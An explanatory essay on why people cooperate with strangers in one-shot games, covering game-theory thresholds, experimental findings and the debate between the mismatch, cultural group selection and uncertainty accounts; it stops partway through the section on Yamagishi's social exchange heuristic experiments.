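# Cooperation in one-shot games: evolutionary mistake or best policy under uncertainty?

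## Why is cooperation in a one-shot game a puzzle?

A one-shot game is played only once with a given partner, so neither player can repay or punish the other in a later round. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Cooperating in such a game means giving something up so that someone else gains. Researchers have run these games in laboratories since the 1950s, usually for real money, and a large share of participants cooperate even with anonymous strangers. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, give everyday examples, such as people who give up a seat on a crowded bus, help a struggling parent carry a pram downstairs, or donate to charities whose beneficiaries they do not expect to meet.

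Both economics and evolutionary biology seem to predict that people should not cooperate in a one-shot game. A person who wants money does better by keeping it, and natural selection should eliminate a trait that makes its bearers help others at a loss to themselves.

### The donation game

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In its simplest form, the donation game, two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give up an amount c so that the partner receives a larger amount b. The payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1 are as follows, with the row player's first.

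| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If the partner defects, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases because the defector avoids the cost of cooperating, so it is the better choice whatever a player believes the partner will do. Two players who follow this reasoning each earn 0, when each could have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

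Biologists interpret the same payoffs as numbers of offspring. Suppose a fraction x of a population cooperates and pairs form at random. A cooperator then earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. Defectors earn 1 more at every value of x, so they leave more descendants however common cooperation is. This makes defection the evolutionarily stable strategy of the one-shot game, as Raihani and Bshary put it, which means that once defection is common, no rare alternative can spread.

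### What a future changes

In a repeated game, the same two people play another round with probability w, the continuation probability, so a partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Each player can then decide whether to help based on how the partner has behaved. A player using a trigger strategy, the bluntest way to do this, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good.

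Against a partner who plays this way, steady cooperation earns 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. Cooperation is therefore the better reply when 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. In general, the condition (b − c)/(1 − w) > b simplifies to w > c/b. At w = 0.9, a cooperator can expect 20 and a defector 3. At w = 0.2, the cooperator can expect only 2.5, while the defector still gets 3. A one-shot game is the case w = 0, where cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3.

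Tit-for-tat is more forgiving: it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It has the same threshold in the donation game. Strategies like these are the usual model of direct reciprocity, which means helping a partner because that partner is likely to return the help.

Cooperation is possible above the threshold but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect have no reason to change however large w is, since a lone cooperator loses 1 and gets nothing back. The threshold also rises as the helper's loss approaches the recipient's gain. If a player gives up 2.9 to give the other 3, w has to exceed about 0.97. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, stress that the size of the sacrifice matters. They observe that ancestral favours ranged from handing over an ounce of meat after a large kill to giving one's life to protect a non-relative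 from a predator, and that for the largest sacrifices, no number of future meetings in a finite life would make up for the helper's loss.

A helper can also profit when onlookers notice the help and treat the helper well afterwards, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. To exclude it, experimenters use anonymous games, in which neither partners nor onlookers can link a choice to a person. In several of the experiments that Fehr and Henrich review, even the experimenters could not tell who had done what, because they saw only aggregate results. When w is zero and choices cannot affect anyone's reputation, the two obvious selfish reasons for helping are gone, provided that the participants believed the game was anonymous and would not be repeated.

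### Three more games

Much of the evidence comes from similar games, such as the public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In the version used for *The determinants of trust*, a study of six OECD countries, four players received 10 units each and chose how much to put into a joint project. The organisers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each unit they contributed. If all four players gave everything, each would end with 16 units, but a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would end with 22.

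In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Fehr and Henrich report that responders in industrialised societies very often reject offers below 20 percent of the sum, and that high stakes change this little (in one Indonesian study the sum equalled three months' income). In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the division. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may be prudent, since a low one could be rejected. But responders who reject offers and dictators who give money away both lose money with no prospect of a return.

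### Strong reciprocity

Fehr and Henrich call a person a strong reciprocator who will sacrifice resources to reward those who have been kind and also to punish those who violate a norm of fairness, where neither act brings any economic return, now or later. They illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, once, and anonymously. Player A chooses first. Player B sees the choice and then responds. Both get 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect; if only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 7. (This is a donation game too, with b = 5 and c = 2, in which everybody starts with 2.)

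Suppose A has cooperated. B can get 7 by defecting or 5 by cooperating, and then the game ends. Someone who helps only to get something back later, from A or from onlookers, will take the 7. A strong reciprocator gives up 2 to repay A, but would have defected if A had defected.

Real people divide fairly evenly between returning kindness and giving nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Henrich review, most of which allowed several levels of cooperation instead of two, between 40 and 60 percent of second movers gave back more when A gave more. Often another 40 to 60 percent gave nothing, whatever A did. Hardly anybody therefore behaves like the average, and a good explanation has to account for the selfish half as well.

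The second mover's choice provides most of the evidence here, because B has no selfish reason to cooperate, while A may cooperate out of calculation. With the payoffs above, A gets 2 for certain by defecting, and by cooperating gets 5 if B reciprocates and 0 otherwise. A purely selfish A should therefore cooperate if more than 40 percent of second movers reciprocate, and 40 percent is about the bottom of the observed range.

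In one extension of the game, A could spend money at the very end to raise or lower B's earnings by 2.5 dollars for every dollar spent. A selfish player would spend nothing at that point, but many A-players paid to reward high cooperation and punish low cooperation. The B-players expected this and cooperated far more than they did when A had no such option.

### How much people cooperate

Cooperation is common even when both players move at once, so that neither can be repaying the other. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had people play eight versions of the game, with neutral labels on the two options and no feedback between games. Depending on the version, students at the University of Nottingham cooperated 28 to 49 percent of the time, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for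 small paid tasks, cooperated 40 to 60 percent of the time. In a further experiment, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played a single game each, so they could not compare one game with another. Their cooperation rates ranged from 47 to 64 percent and averaged a little over half.

Of the students who played all eight versions, a quarter always defected, 8 percent always cooperated, and the other two thirds switched according to the payoffs. The size of the payoffs should make no difference to someone who cares only about their own money, because defection earns more in every version.

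Researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. In *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, Mengel (2018) found that the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explained why some one-shot games drew more cooperation than others. Gächter and colleagues found no reliable effect of that risk in their own experiments. In all of them, a larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection raised cooperation. When they re-analysed Mengel's data using only the games in which mutual cooperation gives the largest joint total, the effect of risk shrank and lost statistical significance, but this left only 36 of 73 games, too few for a firm conclusion.

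In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) let players choose how much to give. At higher ratios of b to c, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but one group gave exactly half whatever the ratio. Larger groups may behave differently. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, doubling each member's return on a contributed unit from 0.4 to 0.8 did not change average contributions. The evidence that people respond to others' gains therefore looks fairly solid for two-player games but doubtful for larger groups.

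*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), the largest recent synthesis, pools 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with 229,528 participants. Communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. Whether people kept the same partner or met new ones made no consistent difference. Similarly, in an earlier synthesis of 511 American studies, cooperation was slightly lower in repeated games than in one-shot games, but the difference may well be due to chance (*Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*).

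This seems inconsistent with the arithmetic of w, but comparisons across studies are a poor test of whether people respond to the prospect of future rounds. The studies differ in much besides repetition, and the average for a repeated game usually includes its late rounds, when contributions tend to have collapsed. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that one-shot cooperation comes only from a few confused participants in an otherwise selfish group.

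People outside universities and rich countries also cooperate. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) offered one choice to more than 50,000 people in 125 countries. In the American version, a participant could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to fight global warming if an anonymous compatriot also took the $70. Worldwide, 69 percent chose the smaller sum, with national rates ranging from 28 percent in Egypt to about 92 percent in the highest country. This figure isn't directly comparable to the ones above, because the benefit went to a climate charity instead of the partner, so people who care about the climate had a reason to cooperate unrelated to kindness to a stranger. Each participant also had only a slight chance of being paid.

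### Two kinds of "why"

Someone who repays a stranger might say that keeping the money would have felt unfair. That is a proximate explanation, because it identifies what motivated the person at the moment of choice. An ultimate explanation shows why selection, or learning during a person's lifetime, made people dislike unfairness enough to give up money to avoid it.

The proximate side of the puzzle is not very hard. The payoffs in these games are amounts of money, and people may care about other things. Suppose a player values each unit the partner gains at some fraction of a unit of their own. Cooperating in the donation game costs the player 1 and gives the partner 3, so anyone whose fraction is above one third (c/b again) will rationally prefer to cooperate, even in a single anonymous game.

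The warm feeling, however, does not change the payoffs on which selection acts. If some people value a partner's gain at one half and others value it at zero, the first group cooperates in one-shot encounters, the second defects, and the cooperators still earn 1 less. Raihani and Bshary likewise argue that even if helping is subjectively rewarding, one still has to ask under what conditions natural selection would have favoured a mind that finds it so. Those conditions may not have been one-shot. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way, which need not involve calculating the payoff of each act. A disposition to help could have brought a net benefit in dealings where w was well above c/b and then also operate in an encounter where w is zero.

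The rival explanations differ over where the benefit came from and whether the one-shot act is an error. They are not all mutually exclusive.

According to the mismatch hypothesis, also called the big mistake hypothesis, human social instincts evolved in small groups where people met repeatedly, and they now lead people to cooperate by mistake with strangers in modern life and in laboratory experiments.

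According to the uncertainty account, nobody can be sure that a meeting is the last one, and selection favours cooperating even on weak evidence of another meeting, because defecting by mistake is worse for the individual than cooperating by mistake.

Proponents of cultural group selection argue that groups with cooperative norms outcompeted other groups, and that this favoured people who cooperate and punish within their group even when they will get nothing in return.

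According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn individually, picking up quick responses that work well in daily life. They then apply these responses in unusual settings, such as one-shot games, until they reflect and correct them.

Raihani and Bshary add partner choice, the idea that helping strangers is a way to find out which of them would make good long-term partners.

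## Why do some call it an evolutionary mistake?

The mismatch hypothesis requires little beyond two familiar ideas in biology: helping a known partner can benefit the helper, and an evolved disposition can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Raihani and Bshary give examples of outdated dispositions from outside social life. People overeat sugar, fat and salt, which were much scarcer in ancestral environments. They also develop phobias of snakes and spiders more readily than of cars and guns, which are now more dangerous.

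Applied to cooperation, the argument has four steps.

1. Ancestral people dealt mostly with partners whom they would meet again, in front of others who would remember what they did.
2. Helping usually repaid the helper in such dealings, so selection favoured dispositions to help.
3. These dispositions do not fully register that a game is one-shot and anonymous.
4. People therefore cooperate in such games, and lose by it.

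Hardly anyone disputes that our ancestors benefited from helping partners they knew. Fehr and Henrich, the most thorough critics of the hypothesis, accept that kinship, direct reciprocity and reputation have powerful effects on human cooperation. But they deny that our ancestors seldom dealt with strangers and that people can't tell when they won't meet someone again.

The argument began as a reply to experimenters who thought existing evolutionary theories could not explain cooperation in anonymous games. Johnson, Stopka and Knights (2003), in *The puzzle of human cooperation*, answered that Fehr and Gächter had rejected those theories for the wrong reasons, so there might be no paradox. Burnham and Johnson (2005), in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation*, went further, arguing that strong reciprocity is nothing new, is maladaptive, and evolved because it benefited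 individuals. They accept that selection between groups could in theory play a role, but consider it neither necessary nor sufficient to explain human cooperation.

If cooperation in one-shot games is an evolutionary mistake, selection should now be making cooperators rarer, as Fehr and Henrich point out, because one-shot encounters are common and people who cooperate in them do worse than people who don't. Evolution can act quickly enough for this to matter, since some populations have evolved the ability to digest milk as adults in the roughly 400 generations since farming began about 10,000 years ago. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to assume that kindness to strangers only slightly reduces the number of descendants people have. That seems plausible for giving up a seat on a bus or a few dollars in a laboratory, but less so for larger sacrifices.

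### Rules that misfire

*The Resurrection of Group Selection as a Theory of Human Cooperation* (Price, 2008) gives the fullest explanation of how a disposition could fail to respond to something the person knows. Price and other evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of selection, see it as a collection of partly independent if-then rules, such as "if something looks like a snake, be wary of it". Such a rule produced good results on average where it evolved, but nothing in it checks whether the results are still good. A critic of the mismatch hypothesis might instead see the mind as a device that works out the payoffs and picks the largest.

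Price borrows two examples from animal research. A toad will keep eating insect-sized metal pellets that an experimenter rolls past it until it is full of metal. A herring gull will care for eggs that an experimenter puts in its nest, even when they are the wrong colour. Neither species evolved with experimenters around. On this view, someone who gives money to an anonymous "Player 2" is in much the same position as the gull.

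A participant may sincerely believe that the game is anonymous. But Price thinks the rules governing cooperation respond to the surroundings, not the instructions. Ancestral people could act unseen only in remote places. A laboratory is crowded, and participants know the experimenters are intensely interested in their choices. So the rules may still produce cooperation there, because the laboratory has none of the old signs of being alone.

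*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it, or makes it worse at doing so. In one type of mismatch, the new environment leads the organism to misrepresent its situation. For example, some part of a player's mind might class Player 2 as an acquaintance. In another type, the organism represents its situation correctly, but its response no longer brings the old benefit. A player might know that there will be no second round and still feel too guilty to defect. Asking players what they believe can therefore test only part of the hypothesis, since this guilt doesn't require a false belief.

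Hagen and Hammerstein (2006), in *Game theory and human evolution*, also argue that theories of the mind are at fault. They review the proposal that norms spread by competition between groups explain the experiments, and conclude that the results instead reveal limits in two models of cognition that economists and evolutionary biologists commonly assume without saying so.

"Mistake" here refers to the cooperator's own reproductive success, for which money in a game is only a stand-in. Cofnas stresses that a mismatch need not harm anyone: a mouse with good reflexes for escaping cats has no use for them where there are no cats, but it is better off there. In the donation game of the previous section, two players who both make the "mistake" of cooperating earn 2 each, while two who defect earn nothing.

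### How often did ancestral people meet strangers?

Nobody can observe Palaeolithic people, so Fehr and Henrich use anthropologists' studies of nomadic foragers and the reports of early explorers. These foragers typically live in bands of about 25, but individuals constantly move between bands. The wider population that shares a language usually numbers at least in the low thousands, sometimes 10,000 to 15,000. In certain seasons, bands gather around water holes, nut harvests or herds. About every twelve years, Shoshone families in North America came together in groups of 75 or more to hunt antelope.

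Disasters mixed people more thoroughly. In the Kalahari desert of southern Africa, the worst droughts strike about twice a century, so an average member of the !Kung, a foraging people, would live through one. The Dobe area covers 64,000 square kilometres and has five "permanent" water holes, only two of which have never failed in living memory. During the drought of 1952, seven groups converged on a single water hole. Many of these people had not used it in living memory and were unlikely to use it again. They had to share water, game and nuts with people they might never see again, when a bad bargain could be fatal. Fehr and Henrich add that the Palaeolithic climate was probably more variable than today's, so such gatherings would have been more frequent.

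The !Kung also travelled in ordinary times, partly because of hxaro, a system of long-term exchange partnerships between pairs of individuals. An adult with grown children had about 24 partners. When food or water ran short, a family might walk 200 kilometres to a partner's camp and stay for several weeks, sharing food and water with everyone there, although they had a lasting tie to only one resident. To keep up the partnerships, an average adult had to cover at least 10,000 square kilometres, an area with more than a thousand inhabitants. A tenth of the partnerships extended over about 140,000 square kilometres, with up to 14,000 inhabitants. People also travelled to find a husband or wife. !Kung spouses were born 70 kilometres apart on average, which implies a search area of some 15,000 square kilometres and 1,500 people.

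Australia, a whole continent of foragers, provides evidence that foragers met strangers. In the Western Desert, thousands of people travelled long distances to places with a particular acacia wood for spears. Elderly Pintupi people, who had not seen a white man until late in life, told an anthropologist that they had constantly encountered strangers, sometimes exchanging goods or news and sometimes fighting. Aboriginal groups over a vast region had elaborate rituals for bringing strangers peacefully into camp, and usually killed those who arrived without performing them. Two peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, had a simpler ritual of the same kind. Several of Magellan's sailors who approached one of their camps for provisions without knowing the ritual were killed at once. Fehr and Henrich ask why foragers would have developed such procedures if they never met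 strangers.

Ancestral foragers may have met strangers even more often than living foragers do. Most living foragers occupy deserts and other land that farmers did not want. The few historical and archaeological examples from richer environments show larger, denser societies with more complex social structures. Raids also brought distant groups into contact. The Tlingit of Alaska raided as far south as Puget Sound, and someone who mistook a raider for a future friend would have suffered badly for it.

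All this seems to rule out the crudest version of the mismatch hypothesis, in which ancestral people spent their lives among two dozen relatives and never met a stranger. Later research has weakened that version further. Qirko (2021) reports in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation* that defenders of the cultural account now cite 2011 and 2019 studies of living foragers as evidence that early human groups were large enough, and included enough non-relatives, for people to deal with unrelated strangers often.

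But unrelated people may know each other well, and even strangers may meet again. A band of non-relatives who camp together for years is an ideal setting for direct reciprocity. Finding many non-relatives in a band therefore counts against the idea that ancestral cooperation was mainly about kinship, but it doesn't lower the continuation probability w.

The Kalahari numbers have a similar weakness. Each is roughly the area someone travelled multiplied by a density of one person per ten square kilometres, so it gives the number of people living there, and the traveller may have met only a fraction of them. The hxaro visits also involved repeated encounters. A family that stays in a camp for three weeks and shares food once a day plays about 21 rounds with each resident. In the previous section's model, a partnership of that length corresponds to w of about 0.95, far above the threshold for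 most favours. The residents also knew whose guests these were, so guests who took food and gave nothing would have damaged a partnership that they might need in the next drought.

Price supports this point with an imaginary case in which two hunters who have never met come across each other while stalking gazelle in a remote place. To treat the meeting as anonymous, one hunter would have to be certain that the other does not know him, will never see him again, and will never describe him to somebody who could identify him. Price remarks that killing a partner was about the only reliable way to keep him from talking. The hunters also have no experimenter to end their interaction, so a grateful hunter can repay the other, or an angry one can attack him, immediately or later.

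Qirko argues that culture also tells people what to expect from strangers. Most societies sort their members into visible positions with known duties. Many tribes have age-sets, groups of people at the same stage of life with their own tasks and markings, and the Plains Indians had military societies, such as the Dog Soldiers, that cut across tribes. Someone meeting a Dog Soldier for the first time would still know a good deal about how he was likely to behave. Qirko concludes that neither widespread misfires nor evolved altruism is needed to explain cooperation with strangers, since people can judge most strangers almost as if they knew them. This is a good explanation of why someone trusts a nurse in uniform, but it works less well for the other player in a one-shot experiment, because experimenters deliberately remove all such markings.

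Fehr and Henrich acknowledge that the evidence is not systematic, because no systematic evidence exists. On balance, it is strong evidence that ancestral people often met others they would probably not see again, sometimes with their lives at stake. The evidence is much weaker for encounters that were certain to be the last and to remain secret.

### Low odds instead of no odds

Fehr and Henrich argue that the important question is how often w was low enough for defection to be the better choice, so they do not need that certainty. They also calculate how low w had to be.

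Take any prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets c if both cooperate and d if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets c + t, so t is the temptation, the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. (Here c is a payoff. In the donation game of the previous section, it stood for the cost of helping.) Suppose that both players use the trigger strategy, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. Steady cooperation is then worth c/(1 − w). A player who defects now gets c + t once and d in every later round, which comes to c + t + wd/(1 − w). Cooperation is worth more when

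w > t/(c − d + t).

In the donation game, where c = 2, d = 0 and t = 1, the threshold is 1/3, as before. If a drought makes keeping one's water far more valuable, so that t rises to 8 while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 8/10. Two people with an even chance of meeting again should therefore share in a normal year and refuse in the drought. As t grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, so when survival is at stake, almost no chance of meeting again is high enough to justify sharing. Fehr and Henrich add that assuming the trigger strategy favors their opponents' case, because such a severe punishment makes cooperation worthwhile at relatively low values of w.

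The threshold always lies between 0 and 1, and ancestral conditions must have put some meetings above it and others below it. If the threshold is 0.7, people who cooperate when w, the probability of meeting again, is 0.8 and defect when it is 0.5 do better than people who cooperate in both cases, so selection should favour those who can tell the difference. Anyone who can see that defection is the better choice at 0.5 should see it even more easily at 0, where there is nothing to gain from cooperating. If the mismatch theorists are right about how selection works, it should have produced people who defect in one-shot games.

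This is a better argument than a count of ancestral strangers. Price's hunters do not settle the matter, because even if no ancestral meeting was certain to be the last, the chance of meeting again could often have been below the threshold. The small size of laboratory favours is no objection either, since the threshold depends on the temptation relative to the gain from cooperation. A threshold of 1/3 is well above the chance that two families from distant parts of the Kalahari would share a water hole again. In the dictator game the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, so in money terms no probability of a return favour would make giving profitable.

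This argument assumes, however, that people who could judge the odds of meeting again in the desert can also judge them in a laboratory. Selection can act only on responses to cues, not directly on w, the probability of meeting again. Cues are observable signs that make a repeat meeting more or less likely, such as an unfamiliar face, a foreign accent or a place far from home. A mind could respond very well to all of these and still go wrong when a printed sheet states that w is zero and everything else in the room suggests a group of fellow students on their own campus. Someone who reasons with probabilities can easily lower w from 0.5 to 0, but a mind that responds to cues such as accents may have no way to make that change.

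Fehr and Henrich reply that people in experiments cooperate less as soon as the instructions remove the prospect of further rounds, so they evidently do take in the instructions. Price answers that people respond to the instructions only partly, so some cooperation should remain. This protects the hypothesis but also makes it harder to test. Fehr and Henrich complain that, as far as they know, nobody has stated it carefully enough for evidence to refute it. Price's emphasis on surroundings does suggest a test. If he is right, cooperation should drop sharply in a game whose setting feels remote and unobserved, even if the instructions stay the same.

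If cooperation in one-shot games is a misfire of the human mind, it is also hard to explain why so many second movers give nothing no matter what their partner does. Defenders can point out that people differ in every evolved trait, such as fear of snakes, but that does not explain why the split between those who give and those who do not is so even, or why selection left it that way.

### What other primates do

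Fehr and Henrich next compare humans with other primates, many of which live in small groups much like those that mismatch theorists imagine for early humans. These primates can tell kin from non-kin, and because at least one sex leaves its birth group, many spend their lives among unrelated animals they meet every day. They therefore have plenty of opportunities to reciprocate directly and build reputations. Yet unrelated primates cooperate far less than humans do, and researchers have observed nothing close to strong reciprocity among them. Fehr and Henrich conclude that repeated dealings in small groups cannot be enough to produce a disposition to cooperate that extends to strangers.

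A second comparison is with captive primates, which zoos and research centres often keep in much larger groups than are found in the wild. This unnatural environment does not make them mistakenly generous. Among wild chimpanzees, our closest relatives, groups of males patrol the borders of their territory and attack smaller parties from other groups, killing the strangers or driving them off. Fehr and Henrich find it odd to suppose that humans have a basic friendliness towards strangers that chimpanzees, with a similar history of small groups, lack.

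The comparison does show that the mismatch hypothesis is incomplete, as Fehr and Henrich themselves conclude from the behaviour of wild primates, because it doesn't explain why humans became so cooperative with familiar non-relatives. But if chimpanzees do little for unrelated companions, they have little cooperation to extend to strangers by mistake, and we can learn almost nothing from their failure to do so about humans, who share food, tools and childcare.

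The zoo evidence is weaker still, because animals in a large enclosure see each other every day and can learn who is who, so their encounters are not one-shot. A proper test would give primates a long series of single interactions with partners they never met again. The border patrols show that chimpanzees distinguish their own group from others, but humans do too, including the people who killed visitors for omitting a ritual.

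That last fact is also a problem for the mismatch theorists. If our ancestors responded to unknown people with suspicion or violence, then the same response misfiring in the laboratory should make people hostile. Kindness can be the mistake only if players treat the unknown partner as an acquaintance, or at least as a member of their own group. That is plausible for two students in the same room, but less so for people who take part alone, online, with a partner somewhere in the same country.

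### Norms instead of mistakes

If one-shot cooperation was not simply a mistake, some benefit must have offset what cooperators gave up. Fehr and Henrich favour a cultural explanation, in which competition between groups spreads cooperative norms.

Competition between groups has an effect only if the groups stay different. Genetic differences are hard to maintain because people who move between groups take their genes along, and Raihani and Bshary note that women, in particular, moved too often for genetic differences of the required size to be realistic. Customs can stay different more easily, since a woman who marries into a new group keeps her genes but may adopt its rules about sharing meat. If most newcomers do the same, two neighbouring groups can exchange members for centuries and still have quite different rules. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) are concerned with competition among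 tribes of at least a few hundred people.

Groups with more cooperative rules should win more wars, insure their members better against hunger and manage common resources better. Their rules then spread as they expand or as their neighbours imitate them. Inside such a group, people punish rule-breakers, so individuals who readily learn and keep the rules do better than those who keep breaking them. Ordinary selection on individuals can then favour genes for following norms, although it would not have favoured them before the norms existed. Chudek and Henrich call the outcome a norm psychology, a set of adaptations for working out, remembering, following and enforcing local norms. Someone who has internalised a norm follows it even when nobody is looking, because breaking it feels wrong. In one of the formal models of competition between groups, selfish people and strong reciprocators end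 up coexisting, much as they do in the experiments.

Alexander (2005), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and are conditionally willing to follow it there. They prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others do, and that enough others expect them to (perhaps with a penalty if they don't). The definition doesn't require people to meet again, so a player has a reason to share even in a one-shot game if she thinks that most people in her position would share and would expect her to. She has no such reason if she thinks that everybody else is out for themselves.

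Alexander agrees with Fehr and Henrich about culture but doubts that evolution produced a specialised mechanism for strong reciprocity. Almost anything can count as a benefit under the right convention, and almost anything can be a norm. People can therefore recognise a kindness or a broken norm using only their general ability to form beliefs and to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Alexander also warns that a model in which strong reciprocity evolves does not show that the human brain contains a mechanism for it, because the same equations can describe genes that spread through reproduction and habits that spread through imitation.

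The best-known evidence for the cultural account comes from experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, which Price reviews. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25 percent of the sum among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. The societies differed in how much people took part in markets and how much they depended on cooperation with non-relatives for a living, and these two differences together explained 47 percent of the variation in average offers. The hypothesis of a universal misfire does not by itself predict such variation, but it is compatible with it if people everywhere have the same disposition and learn locally when to use it.

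Qirko reports that critics of mismatch theory also doubt that misfires could sustain the huge joint enterprises of the last several thousand years. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) argue that if people organise cooperation through culturally transmitted rules that limit individual deviance, no existing alternative to cultural group selection is clearly a complete explanation. This argument is stronger for armies and taxation than for Player 2, because large institutions usually have inspectors and penalties, and the anonymous game has neither.

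The cultural account also has weaknesses. It depends on people copying those around them even to their own disadvantage. Raihani and Bshary cite models in which nonconforming strategies beat conforming ones, and others in which conformity makes it harder for helping to evolve. They also cite field studies that found as much variation in cooperation within one culture as earlier work had found between cultures, and attributed it to local population and ecology. If this is right, some of the variation that earlier work attributed to cultural norms may have come from local differences between villages.

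Price accepts that conquest and imitation spread many customs. But he thinks that the basic ability to cooperate in groups has biological roots, and that researchers should exhaust individual-level explanations before turning to group-level ones. *The Evolutionary Origins of Cooperation in the Hominin Lineage* (2022) similarly objects that Boyd and Richerson's version presupposes cooperative behaviour among our Pleistocene ancestors, and so cannot explain how human cooperation began. Even so, norms could still have extended cooperation to strangers later, which would be enough to explain the results of the one-shot experiments.

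Raihani and Bshary's most serious objection is that cultural competition should favour kindness towards one's own group and indifference or worse towards everyone else, yet a player in an anonymous game has no particular reason to think the partner belongs to that group. If players treat the partner as a member anyway, the cultural account also depends on a misfire, in which they respond to the partner as one of their group rather than as someone they will meet again. Group members and future partners would have been hard to separate in ancestral groups, because the people one was most likely to meet again were members of one's own group.

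## Can kindness be the best policy when a repeat meeting is uncertain?

People who don't know whether they will meet someone again can make two mistakes. They can cooperate with someone they will never see again, or defect against someone they will meet many times. The uncertainty account depends on the second mistake hurting them more than the first.

In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) describe a tired traveller at an airport where cabs are scarce. A stranger asks to share one, and the traveller refuses, only to discover at a job interview the next day that the stranger heads the department. The traveller had good reason to think they would never meet again, and most such refusals have no consequences. But sharing a cab is such a small inconvenience that even a small chance of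 avoiding a large loss can make it worthwhile.

Others had already made this argument in words, but had not convinced the researchers who explain cooperation by cultural norms. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) therefore built a model, in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, to find how small the chance of another meeting can be with kindness still the best policy.

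### Two errors with unequal costs

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, helping gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the helper. Suppose that repeated games last ten rounds on average and that the partner plays tit-for-tat. A player who cooperates in what turns out to be a one-shot game loses 1 point. A player who defects from the start in what turns out to be a repeated game loses 17 points on average, because steady cooperation would have earned 20 and defecting earns 3.

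With a given set of cues, a player can make one error less often only by making the other more often. Someone who becomes more suspicious of strangers will waste fewer favours but lose more good partners. Smoke alarms involve the same trade-off. A sensitive alarm goes off whenever someone burns toast, and people put up with this because an alarm that stays silent during a fire is much worse.

In 2000, Haselton and Buss built a general theory on this idea, which they called error management theory. They argued that selection shapes our judgements to minimise the total harm from errors, even if this makes errors more frequent, and applied this to how people judge the sexual interest of potential mates. In the same year, Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi applied similar reasoning to cooperation, eleven years before Delton and colleagues published their model.

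### The social exchange heuristic

Yamagishi's group proposed that people have a social exchange heuristic, a rule of thumb that makes free-riding (taking a partner's help without returning it) seem neither possible nor desirable. *The Social Exchange Heuristic* (Yamagishi, Terai and colleagues, 2007) compares two mistakes people can make about free-riding. If they wrongly think others would catch and punish them, they lose c, the amount they give up to do one unnecessary favour. If they wrongly think they would get away with it, they may lose the gain of b − c from every later exchange, perhaps with a whole community that now avoids them.

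This claim is broader than the one in Delton and colleagues' model because it covers gossip and punishment by third parties as well as repeat meetings. Yamagishi and colleagues are also less specific about the heuristic's origin, leaving open whether natural selection, individual learning or the imitation of successful people produced it.

When the heuristic is active, a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, and so wants to cooperate if the partner will. This fits the one-shot experiments that Yamagishi and colleagues review, in which the players moved in turn. Between 61 and 75 percent of second movers in Japan, the United States and South Korea cooperated after the first mover had cooperated, while 88 to 100 percent defected after the first mover had defected.

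Their own experiments tested whether small changes in the situation stop people from using the heuristic. In the first, 78 Japanese students each received 400 yen (about $3.50), which they could keep or give to an anonymous partner, who would get double. Of those who played straight away, 70.6 percent gave the money. Another group had to think about two versions of the game and choose one before they were in a game with anyone, and only 37.0 percent of them gave. This group mostly chose the version in which both players move at once, which draws less cooperation, but that accounts for only about 5 points of the 34-point gap. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose may simply have made people think harder about the payoffs.

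The second experiment avoided this problem. All 105 students played the same anonymous one-shot game with 800 yen each. The experimenters told half of them that they already had a partner, and the other half that they would be matched after everyone had decided. Those with a partner gave 335 yen on average, and those without gave 219. Afterwards, 94 percent of those with a partner and 73 percent of the others said that mutual cooperation would satisfy them more than exploiting the other player. Men accounted for most of the difference in giving, although the sample was too small to establish that men and women react differently.

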